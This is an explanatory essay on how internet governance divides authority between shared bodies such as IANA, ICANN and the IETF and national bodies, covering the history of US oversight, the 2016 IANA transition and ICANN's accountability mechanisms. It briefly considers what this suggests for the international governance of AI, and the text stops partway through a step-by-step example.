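# Lessons from internet governance for dividing control of AI between nations and shared international bodies

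## What is shared and what is national on the internet

Internet governance covers the rules and institutions that keep the internet working as one network, and the laws that apply to what people do on it. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks owned by telephone companies, universities, firms and governments, and no single body runs the whole. The owners have to agree on a few things, chiefly who holds which names and numbers, and a handful of mostly private organisations keep the records. States govern nearly everything else, including the cables on their territory, the companies that operate there and the people who go online. Since about 2017, writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have asked whether states could divide authority over AI in a similar way, sharing some functions and keeping the rest under national control.

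### Three master lists and the bodies behind them

A machine on the internet needs an IP address, a number such as 192.0.2.1 that other machines use to send data to it. If two networks gave the same numbers to different machines, data would go to the wrong place. People find names easier than numbers, so the domain name system (DNS), a directory spread over many computers, translates names such as example.com into IP addresses. The names form a tree, read from right to left, and the last part, such as .com or .br, is the top-level domain. The root zone, at the top of the tree, is the master list of the servers responsible for each top-level domain.

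A protocol is a procedure that machines follow when they exchange data. Most protocols use codes, called protocol parameters, whose meaning both sides must know beforehand. The Internet Society's *The IANA Functions* (2014) illustrates all three lists with one email. The sending and receiving servers each have an IP address, each email address has a domain name after the @ sign, and a protocol parameter identifies the type of the attached file so that the reader's computer can open it with the right program.

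The work of maintaining these lists is called the IANA functions, after the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority. IANA is now a service provided by Public Technical Identifiers, an affiliate of ICANN. The United States government oversaw the work under a contract that expired in 2016 (Managing IP, *Domain name system transitions to private sector*). IANA's staff apply policy that other organisations write (IANA, 2015).

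ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, is a non-profit corporation in California. It is responsible for the IANA functions and coordinates policy for generic top-level domains such as .com and .org, which belong to no particular country. The companies that run these domains sign contracts with ICANN that bind them to its policy. ICANN's bylaws bar it from regulating the services that use internet names and numbers, or the content those services carry, beyond what its mission expressly allows. After ICANN's October 2025 meeting in Dublin, the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, described a dispute over this limit in the case of criminals who register names that imitate banks. Some participants thought ICANN's narrow definition of abuse let these criminals operate, while others feared that wider powers could lead to censorship.

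The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), founded in 1986, writes the internet's core protocols. Anyone may take part, and participants do much of their work by email. They publish the results in a numbered series of documents, the Requests for Comments (RFCs). The IETF cannot make any company or country adopt its standards. When a new protocol needs a table of codes, the IETF's engineers specify the table and IANA maintains it.

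Five regional internet registries distribute IP addresses, one each for North America; Latin America and the Caribbean; Africa; the Asia-Pacific region; and Europe, the Middle East and Central Asia. Each is a membership association, mostly of network operators. IANA gives a registry a large block of addresses, and the registry distributes smaller blocks to networks in its region under rules that its own community has agreed. In some countries, a national registry distributes the addresses to networks.

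### What states control at each layer

Writers on internet law usually divide the internet into layers, following the law professor Yochai Benkler. In the common version, described in Keller's *A Gaudier Future* (2002), physical infrastructure is at the bottom, the "logical" layer of protocols and code is above it, and content travels over both.

The physical layer consists of cables, masts, exchanges and data centres. Because this equipment has a physical location, a state can license the companies that build it, refuse a cable permission to land, or order an operator to switch its equipment off. Private firms own most of it, as Analysys Mason's *The internet is governed by no one and everyone* points out, but they own it under some country's property and telecommunications law.

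At the content layer, states apply their existing laws on fraud, defamation, copyright and much else. Courts order websites to remove material, and regulators fine the companies that refuse. A state's power to enforce these orders depends mostly on whether the company has staff, assets or customers in the country.

The shared bodies work at the logical layer, but states can act on it too. A government can order the internet providers in its territory to stop translating a particular domain name. The Stimson Center notes that this practice, called DNS blocking, is widely criticised for its effect on ordinary users' access. A blocking order does not change the root zone, and it affects only the customers of providers that obey. States can also use company law, because the shared bodies are private organisations with no territory of their own. ICANN is subject to Californian courts, and each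 regional registry to the courts where it is based.

### Looking up a Brazilian address

Suppose someone in Brazil types www.example.com.br into a browser. *Brief Overview of the Root Server System* (Conrad, 2020) describes the general sequence of steps that follows, and the Brazilian details come from the organisations that run .br.

1. The browser passes the name to a resolver, a program that looks up names and that usually runs at the user's internet provider. If the resolver has recently looked up the same name, it returns the stored answer and the search ends there. *Authority here is national:* a Brazilian court can order the provider to refuse the name.

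2. If the resolver has nothing in store, it sends a query to a root server. Twelve organisations operate these servers from thousands of sites, and NIC.br, the Brazilian registry organisation, hosts copies of some of them, so the query need not leave the country. The server returns a referral, which for .br lists six name servers, a.dns.br to f.dns.br. *Authority here is shared:* the referral comes from the root zone that IANA keeps. A copy in Brazil serves the same data as a copy in Japan, and cryptographic signatures allow resolvers that check them to reject an altered answer.

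3. The resolver sends the query to one of the six .br servers, which returns the name servers of example.com.br. *Authority here is national:* NIC.br keeps the register, which held 5.41 million names in April 2025 according to Neves (2025), its technical director. It carries out the decisions of the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), which IANA lists as the manager of .br.

4. The resolver queries the site's own name server and receives an IP address. *The site's owner chooses which machine the name points to.* The number itself, if the machine is in Brazil, came down a chain that begins with IANA, passes through the regional registry for Latin America and ends with NIC.br, so *shared and national bodies each had a part in it.*

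5. The browser connects to that address. *The two machines follow IETF protocols, which are shared, over cables and under content laws that are national.*

The shared referral in step 2 is a small part of the lookup, and resolvers seldom need it. The root server operators say in their *FAQ* that typically under 1% of queries require a new contact with the root, because resolvers may store its answers for up to two days. But without that referral, nobody could look up any name once the stored copies had expired.

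The government takes part in Brazil's national internet bodies, but they are not government offices. Nine of the 21 members of CGI.br, the steering committee, represent the federal government. The other twelve come from business, civil society and science, and include one internet expert. NIC.br's *Who we are* shows that three of the seven members of its board represent the government. However, the state created CGI.br through a 1995 ministerial ordinance, which a presidential decree amended in 2003, and another decree could presumably remake it.

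### Changing who runs a country's domain

Country-code domains such as .br and .ie account for nearly 40% of domain registrations worldwide, according to industry figures for the end of 2025 cited by Oladipo in *Introduction to the ccNSO*. Each domain has a manager, and the root zone has to record where that manager's servers are. National and shared authority meet most directly when a domain's manager changes.

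The principles go back to Jon Postel, the American computer scientist who ran IANA in its early years. In *Domain Name System Structure and Delegation*, Postel (1994) described the manager of a country's domain as a trustee for both the nation and the global internet community, and considered talk of "rights" and "ownership" inappropriate. He also kept IANA from having to decide which territories are countries. IANA takes the two-letter codes from ISO 3166-1, a list from the International Organization for Standardization that has many other uses. If a code is removed from that list, its domain must close too, normally within five years.

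Anyone who wants to become the manager of a country-code domain must now send IANA evidence to support the request. IANA's *Delegating or transferring a country-code top-level domain (ccTLD)* requires the current manager's consent, signs of support from local internet users and businesses, a plan for a safe handover, and a statement from the government that it supports the change or does not object. Speaking as head of IANA, Davies (2024) told government representatives in *Understanding ccTLD delegation and transfer* that the policy gives them no basis for appointing a manager unilaterally.

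Ireland completed the transfer procedure for its domain, .ie, in 2026, on the second attempt. University College Dublin had managed .ie since 1988. In July 2000 it handed the daily work to a company, IE Domain Registry, but the university's name stayed in IANA's records. According to IANA's *Report on the Transfer of the .IE (Ireland) top-level domain* (2026), the company applied for formal recognition in February 2011 with the university's backing. The communications department and the telecommunications regulator both declined to support the application, and the regulator thought the department should hold the domain. IANA closed the request that May without taking a side, and the company went on running .ie in the university's name for another fifteen years.

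The matter moved forward once the Irish had settled it among themselves, with every decision up to that point made nationally. The government held a public consultation from December 2024 to February 2025, and the responsible minister then agreed terms with the company. The terms commit the company to make policy with all interested groups, follow good security practice and keep a procedure for disputes over names, according to the Department of Culture, Communications and Sport's *Minister for Culture, Communications and Sport establishes Terms of Endorsement*.

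The shared stage began on 26 April 2026, when IANA received the formal request. Its staff confirmed that "IE" was still on the ISO list, that the university consented, that the minister and four other interested parties supported the change or did not object, that the company was in Dublin, and that it could run the domain competently. ICANN's board then had the narrower task of checking that IANA had followed the proper procedures, according to the board paper, which is in the same bundle as ICANN's *Board Risk Committee Charter Amendment* (2026). The board voted for the transfer in July (Murphy, *Ireland’s .ie formally changes hands*, 2026), and IANA's *ie* entry, last updated on 23 July, names the company as manager. Nothing technical changed, but if the domain's servers had changed, Verisign, the American company that maintains the root zone file, would have entered the new ones.

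So the Irish decided who should run .ie, and IANA and ICANN decided whether the Irish had agreed. That check gave effect to the government's refusal in 2011, and it would also have stopped a government that tried to replace an unwilling manager through IANA. IANA can act without consent only if the manager has committed serious misconduct, "egregious or persistent" in the words of the policy that Davies quoted. Davies also gave a practical reason for the rule. IANA can change the entry in the root zone, but it cannot move the customer records, which the old manager holds.

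National law can still reach a country's domain under these rules. An ICANN working group on the rules acknowledged that ultimate authority over public policy in a country rests with its government and legislature. A state that wants control can pass laws that bind the company that runs its domain, if that company is on its soil. IANA also accepts state bodies as managers. Libya's domain passed to one, the General Authority of Communications and Informatics, in 2025. The old manager could not consent because it had been dissolved in 2010, according to IANA's *Report on the Transfer of the .LY (Libya) top-level domain* (2025). CENTR's *ICANN86 Sevilla highlights from the ccNSO meeting* describes national arrangements that range from government to private oversight, and from no regulation to strict rules. The shared root can accommodate all of them because each country only has to provide working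 servers and an undisputed contact.

### Who decides, and why anyone complies

ICANN, the IETF and Brazil's committee are multistakeholder bodies, in which governments, companies, technical experts and civil society all take part in decisions. In multilateral bodies, such as the United Nations General Assembly and the International Telecommunication Union (the UN agency for telecommunications), states are the members and make the decisions. Others may attend and sometimes speak, but they do not vote. The distinction depends on who decides, not on scale, so a national body like Brazil's can be multistakeholder. It matters to those outside government. The Stimson Center found that much of civil society felt its part in recent UN talks on cyber security was symbolic.

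Neither ICANN nor the IETF can force a network to use the root zone that IANA keeps, and no treaty requires it. Networks use it because they would be worse off with any other. The Internet Architecture Board's *IAB Technical Comment on the Unique DNS Root* (2000) explains that DNS software assumes a single root and cannot choose between conflicting ones, so with two roots, customers of different providers could click on the same link and arrive at different sites. Each resolver's operator in effect chooses which root servers to trust, but an operator who chose differently from the rest would cut its own customers off from names that everyone else could use. Rival roots existed around 2000, but only a few enthusiasts used them.

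Sites keep using the common root out of inertia as well as self-interest. Resolver software comes with the addresses of the root servers already filled in, and the Board observed that many sites leave them unchanged for years. The root server operators commit to serving IANA's list complete and unaltered. They warn in their FAQ that they may decline or ignore requests to block a country or a top-level domain.

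Self-interest leads governments and internet providers to keep in common only what their networks need to work together. A provider that blocks a gambling site on its government's order can still reach the rest of the internet, and the government loses nothing by giving the order. So a state can censor heavily at home and still use the same DNS root as everyone else.

### The question for AI

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called its weights. Developers set the weights through training, which means running the model on large amounts of data and adjusting the weights step by step. Deployment means making the model available for use, for instance through a website or inside another company's software. Training and deployment both require compute, the chips and data centres that do the calculations. The finished weights are a file, and anyone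 with a copy and enough compute can run the model.

Some parts of AI resemble the national side of the internet. Data centres, like cables, stand on some state's territory, and companies that deploy models have offices and customers that courts can reach. It is much harder to find a counterpart to the root zone. A resolver that uses a private root cannot reach most of the internet, but a model works just as well if its developer consulted nobody. It may still be useful for countries to test models by the same methods, or for AI systems from different companies to identify themselves to one another in the same way.

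## 1983 to 2013: how the shared registries came to depend on one government

In 1983 engineers funded by the United States Defense Department introduced the domain name system because the single list of machine names they had been using had become too laborious to maintain. Jon Postel, who helped develop the new system, already kept the network's lists of names and numbers. He had started this work as a graduate student in Los Angeles and continued it at the University of Southern California under contracts with the Defense Department's research agency. People called the work IANA, but no legal entity of that name existed, according to *Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998) by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department.

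Postel relied on the trust of other engineers. One of them, John Klensin, recalled in the Internet Hall of Fame's profile of him that Postel sought advice widely but insisted on making the final decision himself and taking the blame. In his 1994 rules, Postel wrote that it was "extremely unlikely" that anyone would create more generic top-level domains. If two parties claimed the same name, the registry was to give each the other's contact details and otherwise stay out of the dispute.

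### Domain names acquire a price

Congress opened the government's research network to commercial traffic in 1992. The National Science Foundation, which funded the non-military part of the internet's infrastructure, then hired Network Solutions to register names under .com, .org and .net. From September 1995 the foundation let the company charge $50 a year for each name, and businesses could not get a .com address anywhere else.

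Network Solutions gave each name to whoever asked first and sent the bill later. Speculators could therefore register a company's trademark as a name at no cost and offer to sell it to the company. To protect itself from lawsuits, Network Solutions began to freeze names that matched someone else's trademark. It did so 166 times in the last five months of 1995 and 905 times in 1997, according to *Department of Commerce* (2000), a review by the General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress.

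New top-level domains would have eased the shortage of names and ended the monopoly, but nobody clearly had the authority to create them. In 1996 Postel proposed up to 150, run by as many as 50 competing companies, and many engineers objected. A committee organised by IANA and the Internet Society then proposed seven, and business groups complained that engineers had dominated the committee. In March 1997 a company called PGMedia asked Network Solutions to add some 530 top-level domains to the root zone, and sued when Network Solutions did not. Network Solutions answered that it could act only on IANA's instructions. IANA replied that it had no authority over Network Solutions and could not create domains without the internet community's consensus. The National Science Foundation then ordered Network Solutions to add none, so in practice the decision belonged to the government agency that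 had an agreement with the company.

Postel showed in January 1998 that the engineers still had some power. Two days before the government published its first plan for reform, he emailed the operators of the root servers that neither the government nor Network Solutions ran. He asked them to copy the root zone from his machine in California instead of the company's machine in Virginia. Eight switched, according to the Internet Hall of Fame. Both machines held the same data, so users noticed nothing, but Postel could now add top-level domains by himself. Ira Magaziner, the White House adviser in charge of internet policy, told him to reverse the change, and he did.

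Postel called it a test. Dave Crocker, another engineer, recalled on an internet history mailing list that Postel had explained weeks earlier that he wanted a way around Network Solutions in case it "went rogue". Bush (2002), also an engineer, wrote on the same list that control had moved to Washington because the test convinced officials and large companies that they could not trust engineers. Bush probably overstates the test's effect, because the government had begun planning the reform the previous summer.

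### Why Washington chose a private body

On 1 July 1997, President Clinton ordered the Commerce Department to privatise the domain name system, and the White House published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, its general policy for online trade. The administration wanted private companies to lead and governments to avoid new regulation. It wanted private bodies, where possible, to organise any common standards the internet needed. It feared that other governments would tax, license or regulate online business before the market had grown, and admitted that it also hoped to prevent this.

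NTIA's first draft, the Green Paper, drew more than 650 comments. The final policy, the White Paper of June 1998, invited private groups to form a non-profit corporation that would take over coordinating IP addresses, top-level domains, root servers and protocol parameters. Some commenters had wanted to give the work to the United Nations or the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a plausible candidate because its members already managed telephone country codes through it. NTIA replied that a private body would be more flexible and could keep up with the internet's growth. It also said that governments and intergovernmental organisations should not take part in managing names and addresses, though they could advise, and each government would keep authority over its own country-code domain.

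The choice also fitted the economic policy of the time. Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, recalled in an interview for *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us About the Future* (Hendrix, 2025) that the United States and Europe had spent the 1980s breaking up or privatising national telephone monopolies. Most of the ITU's member governments had run such monopolies, and the Clinton administration did not want the internet subject to the same kind of regulation.

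Ronda Hauben, a writer on the internet's history, objected in CircleID's *The Internet And Its Governance* that officials had fixed only one condition, that the new body be "private", and had never asked what role governments should play. She compared this to asking drivers to devise their own system of number plates. Magaziner had told her in 1998 that the body would resemble the IETF, though he conceded that the IETF's work affected fewer interests. A larger difference was that IETF standards are voluntary, while a company that wanted a new top-level domain would need the new corporation's consent.

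Postel submitted the founding documents of that corporation, ICANN, on 2 October 1998, and died later that month after a heart operation. The department received four other proposals, one of them from Hauben. GAO reported that Postel had chosen most of ICANN's first board after inviting suggestions. Commerce officials told GAO's auditors that they had played no part in the selection. On 25 November the department signed a memorandum of understanding with ICANN. NTIA had wanted the corporation to be in the United States because the staff and expertise were there. It told foreign critics that any other location would have provoked similar complaints.

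### What the United States could do under the contracts

NTIA intended the government to withdraw by 30 September 2000 at the latest. In the meantime, the Commerce Department kept control through agreements with ICANN and Network Solutions. ICANN signed the memorandum, a research agreement on the root servers and a contract to perform the IANA functions. In September 1998 the department took over the National Science Foundation's existing agreement with Network Solutions. The following month the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Amendment 11 to Cooperative Agreement Between NSI and U.S. Government* (1998) required the company to get written direction from a U.S. official before making or rejecting any change to the root zone.

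To replace one of .br's name servers, for example, the domain's manager sent a request to IANA, now part of ICANN, which checked it and passed it to the Commerce Department. Once an official approved it, Network Solutions edited the root zone file and distributed it to the root server operators. Verisign, which later absorbed Network Solutions, did this work under the same agreement until 2016, according to NTIA's *Verisign Cooperative Agreement*.

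The department could do more than approve or refuse ICANN's requests. Karl Auerbach, a former ICANN director, argued in a comment on CircleID's *NTIA reveals how it manages the root zone* that officials could alter those requests, or bypass ICANN and write their own instructions to Verisign. An amendment to the memorandum also required ICANN to seek the department's approval before changing the contract for .com, .net and .org or giving those domains to another company. ICANN's contract for the IANA functions ran for a fixed term, so the department could give the work to someone else when it expired.

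On paper, an American official could have ordered a country's domain removed from the root zone, but the order might have failed. The government had a role in running only about half the root servers, and the operators of the others could have refused to use the altered list. Deleting a domain for political reasons would also have given many countries a reason to build another root. The contracts gave the United States no power over websites, cables or internet companies in other countries.

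In July 2000, two months before the September deadline, GAO found that the Commerce Department had no plans to hand over the root server system. The auditors could not tell whether the department could legally do so, because Congress had never passed a law on the subject and the system might include government property. After the deadline had passed, *E Pluribus ENUM* (McTaggart, 2001), a law student's study of telephone and internet numbering, described ICANN as having management responsibility and limited administrative authority, while the United States kept "residual policy authority".

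### The elected directors

ICANN could already impose detailed conditions on businesses. After the board approved seven new top-level domains in November 2000, its staff negotiated contracts covering nearly every aspect of how the operators would run the domains. Weinberg, in *ICANN, "Internet Stability," and New Top Level Domains*, found nothing comparable in Postel's time. Critics outside ICANN wanted a way to hold its directors to account. According to Mueller, who campaigned for an elected board, the Commerce Department had sided with the critics in 1998 and recognised ICANN on condition that it create a membership with a role in elections.

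ICANN held its only worldwide election in October 2000. It had first planned to let internet users elect nine of its 19 directors but opened only five seats, one for each region of the world. About 34,000 people voted online. North Americans elected Auerbach, an engineer and a critic of ICANN, and Europeans elected Andy Müller-Maguhn of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. Mueller told Hendrix that the rest of the board isolated the critics and kept them out of its decisions.

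In December 2002, new bylaws abolished the elections. A nominating committee, drawn largely from ICANN's constituent groups, chose eight of the 15 voting directors. The bodies that make policy for generic domains, country-code domains and IP addresses chose two each, and ICANN's president held the remaining seat. Individual users got an advisory committee and, in 2010, one voting seat on the board.

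There were reasonable arguments against the elections, since a few tens of thousands of voters could hardly represent several hundred million internet users, and a well-organised company or government could have signed up enough supporters to win a seat. ICANN replaced the elections with consultation, which let outsiders join working groups and comment on proposals but not remove the people who made the decisions. The Commerce Department could, in effect, remove them by giving its contract to another organisation. Mueller believes that the department kept its role for so long because few people trusted ICANN without it.

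### The World Summit, 2003 to 2005

Other governments had no share in this supervision, and they objected at the World Summit on the Information Society, a United Nations conference that met in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005. As Mueller summarises their complaint, Washington had set up a governing body and kept all the power over it. They also thought it inconsistent to defend ICANN as a private, multistakeholder body while one government supervised it. Some wanted an intergovernmental body to take over. In June 2005 the Commerce Department announced that the United States would keep its role in authorising changes to the root zone, in effect withdrawing the 1998 promise.

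The governments agreed on the Tunis Agenda, which left the contracts alone. It defined internet governance as the development and application of shared principles, rules and procedures that shape the internet's evolution and use, by governments, the private sector and civil society "in their respective roles". This covered far more than registries, whereas NTIA had insisted in 1998 that its policy dealt only with names and addresses and was not a system of "governance". The Agenda also left open who would have the final say. Supporters of ICANN could cite the definition, which listed the three groups together, while states that wanted more control could cite another paragraph, which made public policy for the internet the sovereign right of states. The Agenda also provided that countries should not be involved in decisions about each other's country-code domains.

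On oversight, the Agenda promised "enhanced cooperation", which would enable governments to carry out their public policy roles on an equal footing, but not in day-to-day technical and operational matters that had no bearing on international public policy. It did not name a body to arrange this or say whether the American contracts had to end. Some governments took it as a promise of a new intergovernmental body, while others thought existing organisations could fulfil it by consulting governments more. The Agenda also led to the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting that discusses these subjects but cannot make binding decisions. The argument over enhanced cooperation was still going on when the United Nations reviewed the summit's results in 2025. In a workshop proposal for the Forum, Mueller says the controversy over American control itself lasted from the summit to 2014.

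### Dubai, Snowden and Montevideo

In December 2012 the ITU's members met in Dubai to revise a 1988 treaty on international telecommunications. Russia and several other states proposed giving governments equal rights to manage internet names and numbers, but withdrew the proposal. The final treaty did not mention ICANN or the root zone, but it included articles on network security and unsolicited bulk messages, and the conference attached a resolution encouraging the ITU to play a larger role in internet matters. The United States refused to sign, arguing that a telecommunications treaty should not extend to the internet. Of the 144 states entitled to sign, 89 did so in Dubai, including Russia, China, Brazil and many African and Arab countries. Canada, Japan, Australia, India and most of Europe were among the 55 that did not.

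The Dubai conference therefore affected ICANN only politically. Mueller recalls that other governments kept attacking the American delegation over the same contradiction they had raised at the World Summit. He says American officials "somehow" became convinced that the best answer was to give up control of ICANN, as they had promised in 1998.

From June 2013, newspapers published documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA), describing surveillance of internet traffic around the world. This too had no direct connection with ICANN. The NSA obtained its data from cables and internet companies, not through the US government's power to approve changes to the list of top-level domains. Mueller agrees that the two were separate, but thinks it "not entirely unfair" that people linked them, since both involved one government's special position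 on a global network. The disclosures revived calls for national control of the internet. They also gave opponents of such control, including civil society groups and the governments of Brazil and several European countries, more reason to want the American role ended.

On 7 October 2013, the heads of the internet's own technical bodies signed a joint statement in Montevideo. They represented ICANN, the IETF, the Internet Architecture Board, the World Wide Web Consortium (which writes standards for websites), the Internet Society and the five regional internet registries. They expressed alarm at the surveillance, warned against dividing the internet along national lines, and called for faster "globalization" of ICANN and the IANA functions, so that all interested groups, including all governments, could take part on an equal footing. The statement had no legal force, but ICANN performed the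 IANA functions under contract to the Commerce Department, and ICANN's chief executive had now publicly asked for an arrangement that gave the department no special place. Five months later the department announced that it would give up its role.

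## 2014 to 2016: how the United States ended its oversight

On 14 March 2014 NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that supervised ICANN, announced that it intended to hand over its role in running the domain name system to "the global multistakeholder community". It asked ICANN to bring the interested groups together to write a plan. The process lasted two and a half years, and participants came to call it the IANA transition.

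NTIA required a plan with broad support that would strengthen the multistakeholder model, keep the domain name system secure and stable, meet the needs of the organisations that used IANA's services, and keep the internet open. It also refused in advance to accept a government-led or intergovernmental organisation as its successor. That excluded the ITU and any new United Nations body, which several governments had wanted since the World Summit. The ITU's secretary-general, Hamadoun Touré, still welcomed the announcement, and in a statement that CircleID (2014) printed, he praised a model "free from regulation by any one government".

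The refusal helped NTIA with Congress. Both houses had passed bipartisan resolutions in favour of the multistakeholder model, and NTIA cited them. ICANN (2014) collected statements that members of Congress made in the following weeks, including one in which a member insisted that the contract should "under no circumstances" pass to a government.

Danielle Kehl, an analyst at the policy institute New America, explained to a House subcommittee why supporters thought the time was right to end US oversight (*Statement of Danielle L. Kehl*, 2015). She pointed out that Washington had always described its role as temporary, and that the reasons for it had weakened since 1998 because most new users lived in other countries and the Snowden disclosures had damaged the American claim to be a neutral steward. If NTIA had not acted, she argued, foreign governments and the technical bodies would have tried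 to force it to.

### Separate proposals and a parallel group

The announcement surprised most of ICANN's participants, according to a 2022 account by Drazek, Carter and five colleagues who worked on the transition. Planning began two weeks later at an ICANN meeting in Singapore. In April, ICANN's leaders promoted the multistakeholder approach at NETmundial, a conference that Brazil had called after the Snowden disclosures.

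In June 2014 ICANN set up a coordination group with members from more than a dozen communities. The group asked the people who depended on each of IANA's lists to propose how to supervise that list, and it combined their proposals into one plan. The IETF wrote the proposal for protocol parameters, the regional internet registries wrote the one for IP addresses, and ICANN's policy bodies for generic and country-code domains wrote the one for names.

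The IETF and the regional registries had the easier task, because they were separate organisations that could sign contracts with ICANN. The IETF already had an agreement with ICANN, dating from 2000, that either side could cancel with six months' notice. Digital Watch's *IANA transition and ICANN accountability* records that the registries proposed that ICANN go on serving them under a similar contract. The names community had no organisation of its own outside ICANN. Domain companies, country-code managers and trademark owners made policy inside ICANN under its bylaws, and the only outside check on ICANN's registry work was the American contract.

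That contract had given the government influence over ICANN. In March 2012, for instance, NTIA cancelled a tender for the IANA functions because no bid, including ICANN's, met its requirements, and ICANN won the work only after improving its offer. Kehl told the subcommittee that NTIA had for years used the possibility of a new tender to extract promises about how ICANN governed itself. Within days of the announcement, Milton Mueller had written that ICANN, like any organisation, wanted autonomy and that other forces in the internet community would have to keep it in check.

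At ICANN's London meeting in June 2014, the groups that make policy for generic domains issued their first joint statement. These groups, which include domain sellers, trademark lawyers and civil society organisations, usually disagree. They demanded a way to hold ICANN's board to account once US government oversight ended. ICANN responded by setting up an accountability working group, which ran in parallel with the coordination group. The working group divided its task into reforms that had to be in place before the handover and others that could wait.

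The working group checked its ideas with 38 "stress tests", imaginary events such as a bankruptcy, a hostile court ruling or a board that ignored its own rules. For each event, members compared what the community could do under the existing and proposed rules. In one hypothetical case, ICANN cancelled a 2009 agreement with the Commerce Department that provided for regular outside reviews of its performance. Nothing would have prevented this, so the group had the reviews written into ICANN's bylaws. In another, the board moved the corporation abroad to escape legal claims. In response to this test, ICANN changed its articles of incorporation so that it cannot leave California unless three quarters of the directors and the wider community agree.

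All this took a year longer than planned, and NTIA extended its contract with ICANN to 30 September 2016. ICANN and Verisign used the time to prepare to change the root zone without NTIA's approval. They ran a new system beside the old one for 90 days to confirm that both produced identical files. ICANN adopted new bylaws on 27 May 2016, and in June NTIA announced that the plan met its conditions.

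### The new arrangements for registry work

ICANN created a subsidiary, Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), to do the registry work, and the same staff continued to maintain the lists. PTI is a California non-profit whose only member is ICANN, and three of its five directors are employees of ICANN or PTI. For names, its contract with ICANN kept many of the terms of the old government contract. For addresses and protocol parameters, ICANN has agreements with the regional registries and the IETF, and passes the work on to PTI.

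The subsidiary, PTI, exists mainly so that ICANN can replace it. If the registry staff were a department of ICANN, moving their work elsewhere would mean taking ICANN apart. Because PTI is a separate company with its own budget and contract, ICANN can move the work elsewhere and carry on making policy. A draft of the new bylaws (ICANN, 2016) would also prevent ICANN from giving up its membership of PTI, or selling PTI's assets outside the normal course of business, if the community objects.

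ICANN's contract with its subsidiary PTI is a weak check by itself, because ICANN may not want to enforce it. The names community therefore asked for several outside checks. The contract sets service levels, such as how quickly PTI must process a request to change the root zone, and PTI publishes its results every month. A Customer Standing Committee, whose voting members come from the operators of top-level domains, reads these reports and follows up on missed targets. At least every five years, a review team from across ICANN's community examines PTI's work in more depth and considers whether the contract still meets customers' needs.

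Verisign still edits and distributes the root zone file, now under an agreement with ICANN. When the manager of .br replaces a name server, PTI checks the request and passes it to Verisign, with no American official in between. Verisign must meet targets for ordinary and emergency changes. The agreement was for eight years, but after three the community could require ICANN to give the work to another company.

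### The Empowered Community

Supervising the registry staff did not address the complaint made in London, which was about ICANN's board. To address it, the accountability group designed the Empowered Community, an association under Californian law that can enforce its rights in court. Its five members are ICANN's three policy bodies, for generic domains, country-code domains and IP addresses, and two advisory committees, one for individual users and one for governments. Each member decides its position by its own procedures, and the association acts when enough members agree.

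The working group first wanted to make the community a legal "member" of ICANN. California law gives members wide powers, including the right to sue directors on the corporation's behalf, and the board objected. The group settled for a status with the legal right to appoint and remove directors, and listed the community's other powers in the bylaws. Using the main powers requires the following support.

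| Action | Support needed |
|---|---|
| Reject ICANN's budget, or its operating or strategic plan | Four groups, with at most one against |
| Reject a change to an ordinary bylaw | Three groups, with at most one against |
| Approve a change to a fundamental bylaw | Three groups, with at most one against |
| Remove a director whom one group chose | Three quarters of that group |
| Remove a director whom the nominating committee chose | Three groups, with at most one against |
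| Remove the whole board | Four groups, with at most one against |
| Take ICANN to independent review | Three groups, with at most one against |

The rules on ICANN's mission, on PTI and on the community's powers are fundamental bylaws, which the board cannot change by itself. In 2002, by contrast, the board abolished elections for directors on its own. If the community groups reject a budget, ICANN operates on a smaller "caretaker" budget until they and the board agree, so the registries keep running during the dispute.

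The community has used its power to approve changes to ICANN's fundamental bylaws. On 3 May 2026 ICANN's board voted to amend the bylaws on the customer committee and the five-year reviews. The amendments allow substitute members on the committee and count the five years from the end of the last review instead of its start. ICANN's secretary notified the community on 11 May, an official said at a public forum transcribed by ICANN (2026), and the groups had until 2 July to decide. The association for IP addresses supported the change because it found no effect on its members, according to *ASO supports ICANN bylaw changes on IANA naming function reviews* (2026) from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. The community certified its approval on 3 July in the Empowered Community Administration's *Empowered Community Approval Notice* (2026).

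### Governments' advice and its limits

Governments take part in ICANN through its Governmental Advisory Committee, which had about 170 members in 2016. If no member formally objects to the committee's advice, ICANN's board must follow it or vote to reject it. The new bylaws raised the vote needed for rejection from a simple majority to 60% of the directors. After a rejection, the board and the committee must look for a solution both can accept, but the committee cannot force the board to do anything.

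The governments' seat in the Empowered Community created a problem, however. Suppose the governments advise ICANN to refuse an application for a new domain, and the board refuses it on their advice. The other groups think the decision breaks the bylaws and want to challenge it. If governments could vote on the challenge, they could protect a decision they had asked for.

Under ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023), governments may discuss a challenge to a decision but not vote on it if the committee's advice was a material factor in that decision. A challenge that would normally need four groups then needs only three. For a vote to remove the whole board, this exclusion applies only if independent arbitrators have already found that the board broke its rules by following the advice.

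### Independent review

The Independent Review Process is a form of arbitration. A person or organisation harmed by something ICANN did, or failed to do, can claim before three arbitrators that ICANN broke its articles of incorporation or bylaws. Before 2016, ICANN treated the results as advice to its board, but the new bylaws make them binding. The Empowered Community can also bring cases, at ICANN's expense.

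The process makes the limits on ICANN's mission enforceable. Kehl had warned that anyone who controls the domain name system will face pressure to use it against copyright infringement, fraud or pornography. A domain company that thinks ICANN has broken the ban on regulating content can now ask arbitrators to decide. But nobody can challenge the terms of contracts already in force on 1 October 2016 on the grounds that they exceed the mission.

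The arbitrators decide whether ICANN broke its rules, but they may not replace the board's reasonable judgement with their own. An applicant can therefore win a case and still not get the domain it wanted, a complaint made in CircleID's *ICANN Accountability Without gTLD Remedies Is Just Documentation*. The process does not cover decisions about who runs a country-code domain, or disputes over IP addresses and protocol parameters. Ireland's domain company, for example, could not have used it to overturn the 2011 refusal.

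### Replacing a bad operator, step by step

Suppose PTI starts taking weeks to make routine changes to the root zone, and the operators of top-level domains want someone else to do the work.

1. *Complaint.* A domain's manager complains to PTI's staff and then, if they do not solve the problem, to PTI's management, which must inform the customer committee. The manager or PTI's president can next refer the complaint to ICANN's ombudsman, an official who handles complaints about unfair treatment.

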